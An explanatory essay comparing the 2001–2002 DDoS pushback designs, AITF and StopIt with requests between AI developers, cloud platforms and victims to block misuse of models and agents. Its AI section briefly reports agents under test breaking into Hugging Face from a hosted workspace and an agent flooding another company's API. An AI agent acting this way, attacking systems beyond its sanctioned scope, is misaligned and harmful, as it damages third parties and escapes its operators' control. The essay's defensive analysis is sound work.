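# Asking Upstream AI Providers to Block Misuse: Network Pushback as a Model

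## The organisations between an AI misuser and the harm

Misuse of an AI model often passes through several organisations before it harms anyone. A fraudster may type requests into an application run by one company, which buys access to the model from a second company, which buys it from a third. An AI agent (a program that uses a model to choose and carry out actions with little human help) may attack a business from servers rented from another firm. Each organisation sees part of what happens and controls part of it, but these are rarely the same part. An organisation that notices the misuse often cannot stop it at its source, and often the one that could has no sign that anything is wrong.

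Network engineers faced this kind of problem during the flooding attacks of around 2000. One answer was pushback, a 2001 design in which an overloaded router signals the routers that feed it, some of them owned by other companies, to slow the offending traffic. A company that asks a cloud platform to restrict a suspicious AI account makes a similar request. How similar depends on each organisation's position between the misuser and the harm, and on what activity it can observe from that position.

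### Floods on the internet

Data crosses the internet in small packets. Machines called routers read the destination address on each packet and send it one step closer to that address, so a packet usually passes through many routers. An autonomous system is the set of networks that an organisation runs under one common routing policy; an internet service provider's networks are the standard example. An operator can set whatever filters it likes inside its own system, but can only ask the operator of a neighbouring system to do the same. This also applies to administrative domains, a broader term for the equipment or services that one organisation runs under its own rules, such as a cloud platform.

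A denial-of-service attack sends so much traffic to a link or server that legitimate users get poor service or none. In a distributed attack, the traffic comes from many machines at once, typically ones the attacker has broken into. Ioannidis and Bellovin point out in *Implementing Pushback* (2002) that any target connected to the network can be attacked this way, even if it has no security flaw. The victim can do almost nothing alone, because a filter on its own server discards the attack traffic only after that traffic has filled the line that legitimate users need.

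In *Source-End DDoS Defense*, Mirković, Prier and Reiher (2003) considered where along its route an attack should be stopped. Detection is easiest at the victim, where all the attack traffic arrives together. Response works best in the network the attack comes from, which can drop the packets before they reach the wider internet and, because it handles less traffic, can take more care to spare legitimate packets. But if the attack is spread over many source networks, each sends only a little of the traffic, which may look ordinary. Moving a defence closer to the source therefore improves response but makes detection harder. Detecting attacks near the victim and responding near the source would avoid this trade-off, but it would need a secure, reliable and scalable channel between the two, which Mirković and colleagues called "still an open problem".

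D-WARD lets a source network infer from missing replies that a victim is in trouble, without a report from the victim. It sits at the exit of the source network and watches traffic in both directions. An ordinary connection slows down when the far end stops answering, but a flood does not. If a flow keeps sending at a high rate while the replies dry up, D-WARD treats it as an attack and cuts it to a fraction of its rate. It cuts further each time it detects the attack again, but never below a fixed minimum, so that a flow can recover from a false alarm. Even during these cuts, it lets through packets from connections it has already classed as legitimate. A company that serves an AI model has no equally simple signal, because the target of a scam message sends nothing back to the model that wrote it.

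### The prompt path

An API, or application programming interface, is an agreed way for one program to request something from another. Companies that sell access to AI models commonly do it through an API, which lets a customer's program send a prompt and receive the model's reply. Each request carries an API key, a secret string that links it to the customer's account. The account is the provider's record of the customer, with contact and payment details and a history of use. A key generally identifies a program or a project, so thousands of people can send requests through the same key.

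When someone asks a homework application for help with malware, the prompt goes first to the application. Its maker may have an account with a reseller, an intermediary that passes its customers' requests to models hosted by other companies. The reseller has an account with a cloud platform, which hosts models and sells access to them. There the prompt reaches a model trained by an AI developer. At each step, the sender may replace the previous API key with its own. The application's maker may therefore know the user's email address, while the cloud platform knows only the reseller and the developer perhaps knows only that the prompt came through the cloud.

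If the developer's software or staff flag the prompt as apparent misuse, the developer may be able to refuse it. But the user has no account with the developer for it to close, and can reword the request and try again. The application's maker could quickly close the user's account, but a small firm that sells homework help probably has nobody looking for malware.

The cloud platform in the middle could monitor for misuse itself. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes one arrangement, in which automatic monitoring keeps and inspects particular logs only when a highly precise test indicates a specific kind of misuse, such as work on a pathogen. The paper also discusses identity checks on cloud customers and the objection that they conflict with privacy rules. It leaves open whether misuse would take enough computing to stand out from other customers'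 activity.

Many users buy directly from the developer, without intermediaries. In these cases, the company that flags misuse also controls the account, so it can act without anyone else's help.

### The action path

An agent's operator, the person or firm that deploys it, usually runs it on machines the operator controls. The agent repeatedly describes the situation to a model through an API, receives a next step, carries it out and reports the result. These steps may be web requests, emails, phone calls or commands on a remote server, and they travel from the operator's machines through hosting services and networks to whoever is at the other end. The calls to the model travel separately to the company that serves it, which may be the AI developer or another firm that hosts the model.

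In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) describe what the model's provider and the victim can each see. They assume that the provider logs each call with its input, output, time, session and account. The provider can't see the agent's tools or its actions in the world, except through what the agent feeds back into the model. The victim has different evidence, such as source addresses, network traffic and damage, but none of it identifies the provider or the account. Chocron and colleagues call this split the "Observability Gap".

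In one of the paper's examples, an operator misconfigures a price-monitoring agent by mistake, and the agent swamps another company's API with requests. That company has a full record of the requests but can't tell which account is behind them. The model's provider could suspend the account immediately, but may see only harmless-looking questions about prices in its log.

The gap appeared in a much more serious case in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its disclosure, Hugging Face described the model behind the attack as "still not known" (quoted in Willison, *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, 2026). The agents launched the attack from an isolated workspace on a hosting service run by a third company, Modal, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more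 than hack Hugging Face* (2026).

Some companies connect a misuser to both the model and the victim. Voice-agent platforms link hosted models to speech software and telephone lines, which, as Chocron and colleagues note, gives scammers a ready-made kit. Such a platform carries both a scammer's prompts to the model and the same scammer's calls to the victim, so it ought to be better placed than most companies to link the two. By contrast, when an operator runs a freely downloadable model on private machines, no model provider has a log of the agent's work, and the victim can turn only to the hosting services and networks.

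### Which way is upstream

In networking, upstream means nearer to the source of the traffic, and downstream means nearer to its destination. A pushback request travels upstream, along the reverse of the path that the traffic took, as Mahajan, Bellovin and colleagues note in *Controlling High Bandwidth Aggregates in the Network* (2002).

The rule is harder to apply when traffic flows both ways, as it does in any exchange of request and reply. When an editor wanted to use "upstream" and "downstream" as fixed labels, Roy Fielding (1998) told the engineers revising HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, that every stream has its own upstream, meaning "where it came from". The ends therefore swap places between a request and its response. Usage still varies. Kazuho Oku (2025) observed on the same group's mailing list that clients are downstream when people discuss delivering content, but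 when they discuss messages, downstream is whichever machine receives the message.

AI regulation also uses "downstream" in a commercial sense. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's text, defines a "downstream provider" as one that builds an AI model into its own system. In this sense, the developer is upstream of everyone who builds on its model. Prompts travel in the opposite direction, from the user through the application, the reseller and the cloud platform to the developer's model. So when a developer flags prompts that arrive through a cloud platform, the platform is upstream in the flow of prompts, even though the developer is its supplier.

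| | Prompt path | Action path |
|---|---|---|
| What flows | Prompts, from a user to a model | An agent's actions, from its operator's machines to a victim |
| Who may notice the misuse | The AI developer | The victim |
| Who is upstream of that party | The cloud platform, then the reseller and the application | The hosting services, and the provider of the model |
| What the upstream party could restrict | A customer's account or key | A rented server, or the account behind the model calls |

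An AI developer can thus be downstream in one case and upstream in another. Its place on the action path is less literal, because the attack traffic never crosses its equipment. It counts as upstream there because its model's output led to the actions.

That looseness creates a practical problem for victims. In the design that Ioannidis and Bellovin implemented, requests pass only between adjacent routers, so each router takes requests only from equipment it is already linked to. A developer and the cloud platform that sells its model are similarly neighbours, and they do business with each other. But the victim of an agent and the provider of the agent's model will often be strangers, and the victim may not know which provider to write to.

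### A warning to a peer

Some misusers use more than one model. Chocron and colleagues cite a lone operator who broke into several Mexican government bodies using both Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. The two companies served the operator separately, and neither was upstream of the other.

If one developer in that position closes the operator's account and tells the other what it saw, the message is a warning between peers rather than pushback in the strict sense. A pushback request asks a neighbour to hold back traffic before it arrives, which the sender cannot do alone, and the sender can watch its own link to see whether less traffic comes. The developer that sends a warning has already dealt with its own account. Whatever the recipient then does protects other people, and the sender may never learn whether the recipient acted. The recipient also has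 less information than the recipient of a pushback request, since it has to work out whether the person in the warning is one of its customers.

The word "peer" can mislead, because network engineers use it for neighbours that exchange traffic. Vern Paxson's *Effective ways to deal with DDoS attacks?* (2002) described routers as sending pushback messages "upstream to their peers". Those peers carry the offending traffic to the router that sends the message. Two AI developers are peers only in the sense that they operate in parallel, without passing traffic to each other.

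### Why comply, and who else gets blocked

Steven Bellovin's *DDoS Attacks and Pushback*, a set of slides presented to network operators in February 2001, lists open problems with pushback, including "Can inter-domain pushback requests be trusted?" and the effect on legitimate traffic. Both problems also apply to requests about AI accounts.

Whether a recipient can trust a request depends partly on who sends it. Bellovin's slides raised the possibility that attackers might manipulate pushback to cause worse attacks, and a dishonest report about an AI account could likewise cut off an honest customer. But even a genuine request may give its recipient no reason to act. Mirković and colleagues observed that the network which installs a defence at the source pays for it while the victim gets the benefit. Having the victim cover the cost is not a simple solution, because networks could then extort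 money for ceasing to take part in attacks. A cloud platform that suspends a paying customer on a developer's word is in a similar position, since it loses the revenue and has to deal with the customer's complaint.

A blocking request can also harm innocent users if it is wrong, or if it is right about one person but too broad. A filter selects its targets by a description, called a signature, that seldom fits only the attacker. Ioannidis and Bellovin sort traffic into three kinds. Bad traffic comes from the attackers. Poor traffic is innocent but matches the signature, perhaps only because it is going to the same address. Good traffic does not match the signature, but congestion may disrupt it because it shares links with the attack.

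In the homework example, the request for malware is the bad traffic. If the reseller blocks the application's key, requests from every student who uses the application become poor traffic. If the cloud platform blocks the reseller's account, requests from users of all the reseller's other applications become poor traffic too. The students also lose more than a web shop's customers would during a flood. The flood was already keeping those customers out, and a filter might let some of them back in. The request for malware did the students no harm until the reseller blocked the key.

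## The original pushback design, 2001 to 2002

Pushback came out of research on congestion, which occurs when more packets arrive at a link than it can carry. In February 2000, floods of traffic disrupted a series of websites across the United States. That year, Bellovin suggested that a router treat too many dropped packets on one customer's line as an attack and send the next router upstream a message to drop more packets for that destination.

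Mahajan and colleagues published a design that deals with both attacks and flash crowds. A flash crowd is a surge of ordinary visitors to one site, such as the audience that slowed parts of the internet during a Victoria's Secret webcast. The two have different causes but look much alike at a router. In both, one aggregate overloads a link. An aggregate is a set of packets that share a property, such as their destination. It may consist of many small connections, so limiting any single connection would achieve little.

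The router has to identify which aggregate is overloading the link and limit it, but it doesn't have to judge whether the traffic is malicious. An AI provider that flags an account has a harder job. A prompt for a scam message puts no more strain on the provider's equipment than any other prompt, so a person or an automated system has to judge what the prompt is for.

The design has two parts, local control and pushback. Local control runs on the congested router alone, without outside cooperation. Pushback is used only if local control is not enough.

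### Finding the aggregate

A router queues outgoing packets until the link is free and drops some when too many arrive. Most connections slow down when their packets are dropped, which resolves everyday congestion. Local control starts only when the losses are heavy and persistent. Debian's *pushback-constants.h*, a settings file from the simulator code for pushback, sets the threshold at a drop rate of 10% over two seconds.

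The router can also use the dropped packets to identify the traffic causing the congestion, instead of examining every packet. If the queue drops packets from all traffic at about the same rate, the dropped packets are a random sample of what is arriving, so the destination with the most drops is probably receiving the most traffic.

It looks mainly at destination addresses, since an attacker can forge the source address of a packet but needs the right destination to reach the victim. An address in the most common format is a string of 32 bits. A prefix is a block of addresses that begin with the same bits: a 24-bit prefix covers 256 addresses, and a 32-bit prefix covers just one. In the method that Mahajan and colleagues describe, the router

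1. picks out the addresses with unusually many drops, for example more than twice the average;
2. groups them into 24-bit prefixes, because most websites use addresses that lie close together;
3. looks within each block for a smaller block that still accounts for most of the drops;
4. merges neighbouring blocks where one description will do for both.

The resulting prefixes are candidates for the signature. The third step matters most to bystanders, since a smaller address block affects fewer of them. But even a signature of one address matches traffic from innocent senders as well as attackers, because it describes the victim. The router has no reliable description of the attackers to use instead.

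Ioannidis and Bellovin used a different method in their prototype, which acts when arriving traffic exceeds the outgoing link's capacity by more than 20%. It looks up the destination of each dropped packet in the router's routing table, which lists where to send packets for each prefix, and selects the prefix with the most drops. If removing that traffic would not relieve the link, it looks for another prefix. If no prefix stands out because traffic has grown everywhere, the router lets its ordinary queue handle most of the congestion.

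### How much to cut

Once the router has a list of aggregates, it must decide how far to restrict them. The accepted rule for individual connections is to share the link as evenly as possible. Floyd, one of pushback's designers, observed in the talk *Aggregate-based Congestion Control* (2001) that no such simple rule exists for aggregates. Nobody would want a router to give a large news site and a home computer equal shares of a link. Mahajan and colleagues therefore restrict the aggregate until the rest of the traffic gets tolerable service, which in the simulator's settings means a drop rate of about 5%.

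Call the excess traffic E, and the arrival rates of the aggregates a₁, a₂ and so on, from the largest down. If the router limits the largest k aggregates to the same rate L, then L has to satisfy

(a₁ − L) + (a₂ − L) + … + (aₖ − L) = E

The router limits the smallest number of aggregates, k, for which the shared limit L is still higher than the rate of the largest aggregate it leaves alone. Suppose three aggregates arrive at 9, 3 and 2 Mbps (megabits per second), and the router has to remove 5 Mbps. Limiting the first to 4 Mbps is enough. If it has to remove 7 Mbps, limiting only the first would reduce it to 2 Mbps, below the 3 Mbps that the second still sends, so the router limits both to 2.5 Mbps. A fixed maximum on k keeps the router from limiting too many aggregates when the whole link is too small.

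Mahajan and colleagues rejected a complete block because the aggregate might be a flash crowd, and because even an attack aggregate usually contains some legitimate traffic. They added that a gentle limit lets the router act sooner, since a mistake does less harm.

In an example from Floyd's talk, a flash crowd cuts the throughput of everyone else on the link to about a fifth of its normal level. If the router limits the crowd to half the link, everyone else keeps at least half of their normal throughput, and the crowd keeps at least half of what it would have had without the limit.

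Packets that pass the limiter join the ordinary queue without priority. If the aggregate's traffic falls below its limit, the limiter stops dropping its packets, so a local limit left in place after an attack does little damage.

The router can also drop a larger share of whichever type of packet dominates the aggregate, such as the connection-opening packets used in some attacks. Mahajan and colleagues warn against favouring a type that looks legitimate, because an attacker could then just send packets of that type.

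### Dividing the limit among neighbours

Local control protects good traffic, which does not match the signature, but not poor traffic, the innocent packets that do match, because these look the same as the attack at the congested router. Pushback also uses the link on which each packet arrived, which forging a source address doesn't change.

The router starts pushback if the aggregate keeps arriving far above its limit for several seconds, a sign that the senders are not slowing down. It can also start pushback if most of the packets are addressed to a port (a number that directs a packet to a particular program) that attackers are known to use, or if a server attached directly to the router requests it. The server can read what visitors are requesting, so it may be able to distinguish an attack from a crowd when the router can't.

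The router then measures how much of the aggregate each neighbour sends. It leaves alone those that send only a small fraction and divides the limit among the rest. In an example from Mahajan and colleagues, three contributing links carry 2, 5 and 12 Mbps of the aggregate, and the total limit is 10 Mbps. An equal split would allow each link about 3.3 Mbps. The first link sends only 2 Mbps, so it keeps all of that, and the other two are limited to 4 Mbps each.

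The last two columns below show the share of the aggregate's packets lost on each link under these limits and the share that would be lost if the congested router alone cut the whole 19 Mbps to 10 Mbps, regardless of where the packets came from.

| Arrival rate | Limit with pushback | Loss with pushback | Loss with local control alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Mbps | 2 Mbps | 0% | 47% |
| 5 Mbps | 4 Mbps | 20% | 47% |
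| 12 Mbps | 4 Mbps | 67% | 47% |

The total loss is still 9 Mbps, but pushback moves most of it onto the busiest link. An innocent customer behind the first link gets full service again, while one behind the third is worse off than before, at least until the request travels further upstream. The designers assume that the link with the most traffic is the most likely to carry the attack. That is reasonable during a flood, but a link can also be busy because it serves a large city.

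The congested router also keeps its own limit in place, in case neighbours that received no request start to send more traffic. Each neighbour that receives a request can repeat the process by limiting the aggregate, measuring which of its own links the traffic comes from, and passing requests on. If all goes well, the requests eventually reach routers where traffic from attackers and traffic from innocent users arrive on different links.

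### The four messages

*Pushback Messages for Controlling Aggregates in the Network* (Floyd, Bellovin and colleagues, 2001) proposed a format for these requests. It was a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, and Floyd and her colleagues wanted an experimental version they could learn from. The draft defines four messages.

| Message | Direction | Purpose |
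|---|---|---|
| REQUEST | Upstream | Asks a router to limit an aggregate |
| STATUS | Downstream | Reports how much of the aggregate is arriving |
| REFRESH | Upstream | Renews a request, and can change its terms |
| CANCEL | Upstream | Ends the limit early |

The signature in a REQUEST consists of destination prefixes, source prefixes or both. Floyd and colleagues called the right form for signatures a major open question and allowed only addresses in the first version, so a router could not, for instance, ask for a limit on all of one application's traffic. The bandwidth limit, in bytes per second, is an upper bound, so an upstream router that is itself congested may let through less.

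The expiration time sets how long the limit lasts if no REFRESH arrives, so the upstream routers return to normal even if the congested router crashes or loses track of a request.

Maximum depth controls how many routers the request may pass through. A value of 255 means no restriction, while 254 lets the request travel up to the boundary of the autonomous system but not across it. With 254, an operator could use pushback throughout its own network without sending requests to other companies.

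Another field gives the type of request. With the usual type, an upstream router passes the request on only if its own limit is causing heavy losses. A second type tells the router to pass the request on regardless, and is meant for aggregates the sender is confident are malicious. This second type is the closest the format comes to giving a reason, since no field holds evidence of an attack or an explanation of how the sender identified the aggregate.

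The third type is a dummy request, which asks the recipient to measure the aggregate and report back without dropping anything. It helps when several upstream routers share one connection to the congested router, which can't measure how much each of them sends. The congested router sends them all a dummy request, waits for their reports, and then sends real requests to the main contributors.

Upstream routers send STATUS messages reporting how much of the aggregate reaches them before they apply their limits. The congested router needs these reports because its own measurements can't distinguish limits that are working from an attack that has ended. In both cases, little of the aggregate arrives. In an example from Mahajan and colleagues, two neighbours report 16 and 7 Mbps, and the router measures another 0.5 Mbps from a neighbour it never asked to limit traffic. The estimated load if the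 limits were lifted is therefore at least 23.5 Mbps. The real figure might be higher, since ordinary senders may have slowed down in response to the losses.

### Why each router must narrow the signature

A pushback request can identify the overloaded addresses correctly and still cause an upstream router to drop packets unnecessarily. Floyd and colleagues give the example of a congested router, X, that asks its neighbour Y to limit traffic to the prefix 128.95/16, a block of 65,536 addresses. Y may send X only the traffic for 128.95.1/24, a block of 256 addresses within that prefix, and send the rest by another route. If Y limited traffic to the whole prefix, it would drop packets that were never going to reach X.

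Y therefore has to search its routing table for the parts of the block that it forwards to X, and limit only those. When it passes the request on, it uses the narrower signature, and the next router checks it again. X can identify the traffic that is hurting it, but it could not narrow the signature in advance, because Y chooses the routes and they are recorded in Y's table.

The procedure works only for signatures that include a destination. The draft notes that purely source-based signatures could be narrowed with the right routing information, but leaves the problem unresolved.

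### What the simulations found

Mahajan and colleagues tested the design in the network simulator ns. They said they meant the simulations to illustrate how the mechanism works and had not tried to reproduce realistic networks or traffic.

In the simplest test of pushback, seven good and seven poor connections competed for a 10 Mbps link with a varying number of attack flows, each sending 1 Mbps in bursts. Without control, the attack took most of the bandwidth. Local control protected the good traffic but penalised the poor traffic along with the attack. Pushback protected both, because routers upstream could separate the poor sources from the attackers.

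A larger simulation tested the effect of spreading an attack across many machines. It had 64 source machines connected through four levels of routers. Ten of them, chosen at random, sent good traffic, and four sent poor traffic. In the concentrated attack, four other machines each sent 2 Mbps during their bursts. In the spread-out attack, 32 machines each sent 0.25 Mbps, so both attacks could reach the same total of 8 Mbps.

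Local control again protected the good traffic but not the poor traffic in both attacks. Pushback helped the poor traffic both times, but that traffic got about 50% less throughput in the spread-out attack than in the concentrated one. With half of all the machines attacking, few links stood out from the rest, so routers often had no basis for limiting one much more than another. Mahajan and colleagues noted that an attacker could go further and have each machine send less traffic than an average innocent user.

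They also tested attacks that switched on and off in unison to try to get through whenever the limits lapsed. These attacks got less bandwidth than a steady attack at the same average rate. The router detected an aggregate within seconds but took about 20 seconds to release it, so each burst could get through only briefly before a long wait for the next opening.

The flash crowd simulation had 32 sources of web traffic for one destination. Ten more sources sent web traffic elsewhere, and would have used about half of the link by themselves. With pushback, the drop rate for this other traffic fell from 30% to 6%, while the crowd's rose by only three percentage points, to 33%. Because the crowd was much larger, a slight cut to its traffic freed a lot of capacity. About 80% of the other transfers finished within a few seconds with pushback, whereas fewer than 40% had finished after six seconds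 without any control.

These are the most striking numbers in the paper, but they are weak evidence for pushback itself, because Mahajan and colleagues report that local control alone gave a similar distribution of transfer times. The benefit came from limiting the aggregate, which the congested router could do on its own. Requests to neighbours help most when an aggregate mixes legitimate and hostile traffic and the two arrive by different routes, whereas a flash crowd has no hostile traffic to isolate.

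### The FreeBSD testbed

Ioannidis and Bellovin also built a working version on FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system. Their test network had six routers, all ordinary PCs that were already old. Link capacity fell from 10 Mbps at the edge to 5 Mbps in the middle and 2 Mbps at the destination.

The last router, R6, was receiving 5 Mbps of traffic for the victim's address from one neighbour, R4, and none from the other, R5. It therefore sent a request only to R4, to limit this traffic to 2.4 Mbps. The limit was 20% above the final link's capacity so that the link would not be underused. Good traffic arriving through R5 for another machine on the victim's network now had a better chance of getting through.

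Ioannidis and Bellovin acknowledge that R6 could have achieved the same thing alone by filtering the traffic from R4. Cooperation made a difference only at the next step, when R4 sent the two routers behind it a request to limit the traffic too. Good traffic for the victim's network was sharing links with the attack there, and some of that good traffic now got through.

The paper has almost no measurements of how well pushback worked. It reports that "initial measurements" showed more good traffic getting through, but gives no throughput figures and no count of legitimate packets lost. It gives more detail on the computing load. The software could analyse 100,000 dropped packets in well under a second, and the machines showed no noticeable slowdown. Ioannidis and Bellovin warned that the load might be much higher on commercial routers, which forward packets with specialised hardware.

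The testbed showed that the software ran and that routers could act on each other's requests. All six routers were in one laboratory, so the experiment could not show whether one company would act on another's request.

### Where the method breaks down

Mahajan and colleagues first discuss pushback's weakness against attacks that arrive evenly from all sides. Their example is a reflector attack through DNS, the system that translates names such as example.com into addresses. The attacker sends queries to many DNS servers and forges the victim's address as the sender, so all the answers go to the victim. If the servers are spread across the whole network, every link brings a similar mixture of unwanted answers and ones the victim asked for, and pushback drops both equally.

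The designers disagreed about how much this mattered. Ioannidis and Bellovin considered it safe to assume that most attacks would be uneven, since even the largest involved at most a few thousand of the internet's many millions of machines, and an attacker would struggle to distribute them evenly around a target. Paxson, another designer, was more cautious. He told network operators in May 2002 that it was unclear how well pushback would cope with an extremely diffuse attack. The 32-source simulation supports his caution, because pushback lost much of its benefit there even though the attack was not spread perfectly evenly.

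A concentrated attack creates a different problem for innocent users close to the attackers. The drop rate for the aggregate, which includes their traffic, rises as pushback requests move towards the source. These users recover if the requests reach a router that receives their traffic and the attackers' traffic on separate links. If both groups are inside a network that does not use pushback, the requests stop at its edge and everyone behind it suffers the same heavy losses.

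An attacker could exploit this by flooding a website from a machine near a chosen user, provoking limits that cut that user off from the site. Mahajan and colleagues reply that anyone who controls a machine sharing a bottleneck link with the user has plenty of other ways to cause trouble. Their reply depends on the attacker having to be nearby, so it would not cover someone who could trigger a limit from a distance, for example by forging a request.

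Pushback can also drop too much traffic. If the other traffic on the congested link falls just after the router sends out its limits, upstream routers keep dropping packets until the next REFRESH, even though the link now has room for them. Local control largely avoids this because it runs beside the queue and can detect when the queue is short. To reduce the risk, Mahajan and colleagues set the limits so that slightly more traffic arrives than the link can carry, and they suggest leaving some of the dropping to the congested router.

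The designers also worried that attackers might target the defence itself. Routers have to check passing packets against every limit in force, so an attacker who provoked many limits could slow them down. The designers expected routers to limit only a handful of aggregates at a time, but recognised that a deployed system would have to withstand attempts to make routers limit more.

### Requests between companies

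In the draft, Floyd and colleagues describe requests as "only advisory", so a router need not comply. It may ignore the bandwidth limit even if it accepts the rest of the request. They say that messages need some form of authentication, even between adjacent routers, but do not choose one. They also expect that an operator's network operations centre, the staff who run the network from day to day, will sometimes want to approve a limit before it takes effect, but they do not define the messages for this. In the section on security, they say only that they will deal with the subject later.

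Ioannidis and Bellovin had a simple way to check that a request came from a neighbouring router. Every packet carries a counter, with a maximum value of 255, that each router reduces by one as it forwards the packet. A request that arrives with 255 must therefore have come directly from the machine at the other end of the link. They thought this check sufficient for adjacent routers under common control. It proves where a request came from, but a neighbour can still be mistaken about an attack or have interests of its own. Agreements between internet providers to honour each other's requests were, in their words, "fraught with security and policy issues".

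They also looked for ways to manage without such agreements. A provider can limit traffic separately on each incoming link at its border, which has much the same effect as extending pushback by one router into the neighbouring network. It can also treat its whole network as one large router. When an edge router detects an attack on a customer, it identifies the border routers where the traffic enters and sends requests to limit it only to those routers, so all the requests stay within one company.

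A provider acting alone can get much of the benefit of pushback, but not all of it. Ioannidis and Bellovin estimated that even the largest providers would receive a sizeable part of the attack traffic from outside, and small ones would receive most of it that way. A provider acting alone can't filter that traffic until it reaches the provider's border, when innocent and hostile packets may already have merged onto the same incoming link.

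Before his February 2001 talk, Bellovin sent network operators a message titled *Proactive steps to prevent DDOS*. He stressed that pushback was a research proposal that nobody could yet switch on, and asked what the designers had missed. His slides for the talk also asked what an operator should do when it receives too many requests.

In May 2002, after Paxson had explained the idea on the operators' mailing list, Christopher Morrow, writing from the large provider UUNET, replied that rate limits would solve nothing and that most providers would not let customers decide how to manage traffic on their networks. He also bet that he could use an insecure version of pushback to make a website unreachable.

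E.B. Dreger, who worked at a smaller internet company, partly agreed with the first objection and said a useful limit might have to be so low that it amounted to a block. But he noted that several providers already let customers influence how their traffic was routed, using labels in BGP, the protocol autonomous systems use to tell each other which addresses they can reach. He wrote that an insecure BGP would also let him make any site disappear. He suggested that customers might pay extra for a connection with better protection against floods.

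Dreger's examples show that providers will accept some outside instructions when they come from a paying customer and concern that customer's own traffic. A pushback request is more demanding because it may come from a network that pays the recipient nothing, and complying may mean dropping packets sent by the recipient's own customers. *A Source Router Approach to DDoS Defense* also cites the difficulty of cooperation between administrative domains, along with the overhead of authenticating participants, in arguing for a defence that each source network runs on its own.

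Pushback did not become an internet standard. Several of its designers worked at the research centre ICIR, whose web page *Aggregate-Based Congestion Control (ACC) and Pushback* was last updated in November 2002 and already listed the draft as expired. Operators later developed other ways of asking one another to filter traffic.

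## How network operators ask one another to filter traffic

To act on a pushback request from another company, a network has to trust its neighbour's account of the attack and use its own resources to stop it. Two later research designs were meant to make such requests easier to trust by changing who sends them and what the sender has to prove. Neither came into general use, and operators adopted simpler tools that rely on BGP or on a contract with a company that filters attacks.

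### AITF: asking the network where the attack starts

Argyraki and Cheriton (2005), in *Active Internet Traffic Filtering*, objected to pushback because of the load it put on routers in the middle of the internet. At the time, a router could check packets at full speed against only tens of thousands of filters per network interface. Suppose ten victims, each under attack from a million machines, send requests to the same central router. Blocking every attacker separately would take ten million filters. Ten filters would be enough to limit all traffic to each victim, but most of the innocent traffic would be lost too. Dreger had made a similar point in 2002, urging designers to keep filter records out of the core of the network.

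The edges of the internet have far more room for filters. A million attacking machines may sit behind thousands of routers, so each router has to block only a small fraction of them. Active Internet Traffic Filtering (AITF) therefore sends the request straight to the edge, skipping the networks in between. Each participating border router writes its address on the packets it forwards, so a packet arrives with a record of its route. The border router nearest the victim is called the victim's gateway, and the one nearest the attacker is called the attack gateway.

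A request then proceeds as follows:

1. The victim asks its gateway to block a flow, and the gateway blocks it at once for about a second.
2. The victim's gateway contacts the attack gateway directly.
3. The attack gateway sends a number that outsiders cannot guess, addressed to the victim. The victim's gateway intercepts it and sends it back.
4. The attack gateway blocks the flow briefly and tells the source machine to stop sending it for several minutes.
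5. If the machine carries on, the attack gateway disconnects it.

Exchanging the number protects the victim from impostors. Only a router on the path to the victim can read the number, so someone off that path can't use AITF to cut off the victim's visitors. A hostile router on the path could forge a request, but it could already block the traffic by discarding it. The attack gateway doesn't require evidence of an attack. It only has to verify that the request comes from the victim's side, because the filter blocks only traffic to that victim.

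An attacker might also forge the record of the route. In one of Argyraki and Cheriton's examples, a machine elsewhere floods eBay with packets that appear to come from Stanford University, to get eBay to block Stanford. AITF routers therefore mark each packet with a value computed from its destination and a secret key. When eBay asks Stanford's gateway to block the traffic, the gateway detects that the value is wrong and replies with the correct one. eBay can then discard packets that appear to come from Stanford but lack the correct value.

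A contract between a provider and its customer sets how many filtering requests the provider will accept from the customer in a given time, and how many the customer will obey from the provider. The provider ignores any requests beyond the agreed rate. A customer without AITF has an agreed rate of zero, so it can't lose its connection for ignoring a request it doesn't understand.

A network that refuses to block attack traffic risks losing all access to the victim. If the attack gateway doesn't answer, or twice fails to block a flow after agreeing to, the victim's gateway can ask the next router along the path to block everything from that gateway to the victim. This gives providers a strong reason to cooperate when the victim is a popular site, but it also harms innocent users. Argyraki and Cheriton imagine a million attackers and 1,000 legitimate eBay customers, all connected through the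 internet provider AOL. If AOL refuses to help, eBay has to decide whether to accept the attack traffic in order to keep those customers. The design leaves this decision to the victim because nobody else can judge how much the lost visitors matter to it.

AITF also saves filters at the victim's end. The victim's gateway needs a filter only for the short time T_tmp that it takes to reach an agreement, whereas the source stays silent for a much longer time T_long. If everyone cooperates, the number of flows blocked per filter is

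G = T_long / T_tmp

With T_tmp at one second and T_long at ten minutes, G is 600, so 10,000 filters can keep six million flows blocked. In a simulated attack by a million machines, the flood cut the victim's legitimate traffic to 12% of normal. With 10,000 filters and full cooperation, that traffic recovered completely in about 100 seconds. In another simulation, half of the attack gateways refused to cooperate, and the victim cut them off but recovered only half of its legitimate traffic.

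### StopIt: a contact point in every network

*To Filter or to Authorize* (Liu, Yang and Lu, 2008) identified a weakness in AITF's identity check. If the flooded link lies outside the victim's own network, the messages that set up the filter have to cross that link and may be lost. In the paper's simulations of an attack on a single destination, AITF failed once there were more than a million attackers.

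Their alternative, StopIt, gives each autonomous system a server that handles filtering requests. They compare this server to an automated abuse contact. Networks publish the servers' addresses through BGP, so routers can recognise StopIt messages and protect them from the flood. A victim sends its request to its local router, which passes it to the local StopIt server. That server contacts the StopIt server in the attacker's network, which finds the attacker's local router and sends it a command to block the flow.

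Before the request leaves the victim's network, the local router checks its record of the last few seconds of traffic for anything sent to the victim by the machine named in the request. If it finds any, it sends that machine a request to stop and contacts the StopIt server only if the traffic continues. The router at the other end checks its own recent traffic before it installs a filter. These checks keep a dishonest victim from filling other networks' routers with pointless filters.

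StopIt also checks that each request comes from the network that the victim's address belongs to. The receiving server uses a secret key it shares with the sending server to verify which network sent the request. It then looks up the victim's address in BGP data and rejects the request if the address belongs to a different network. A separate system called Passport puts cryptographic stamps on packets so that attackers can't forge another network's addresses as their source.

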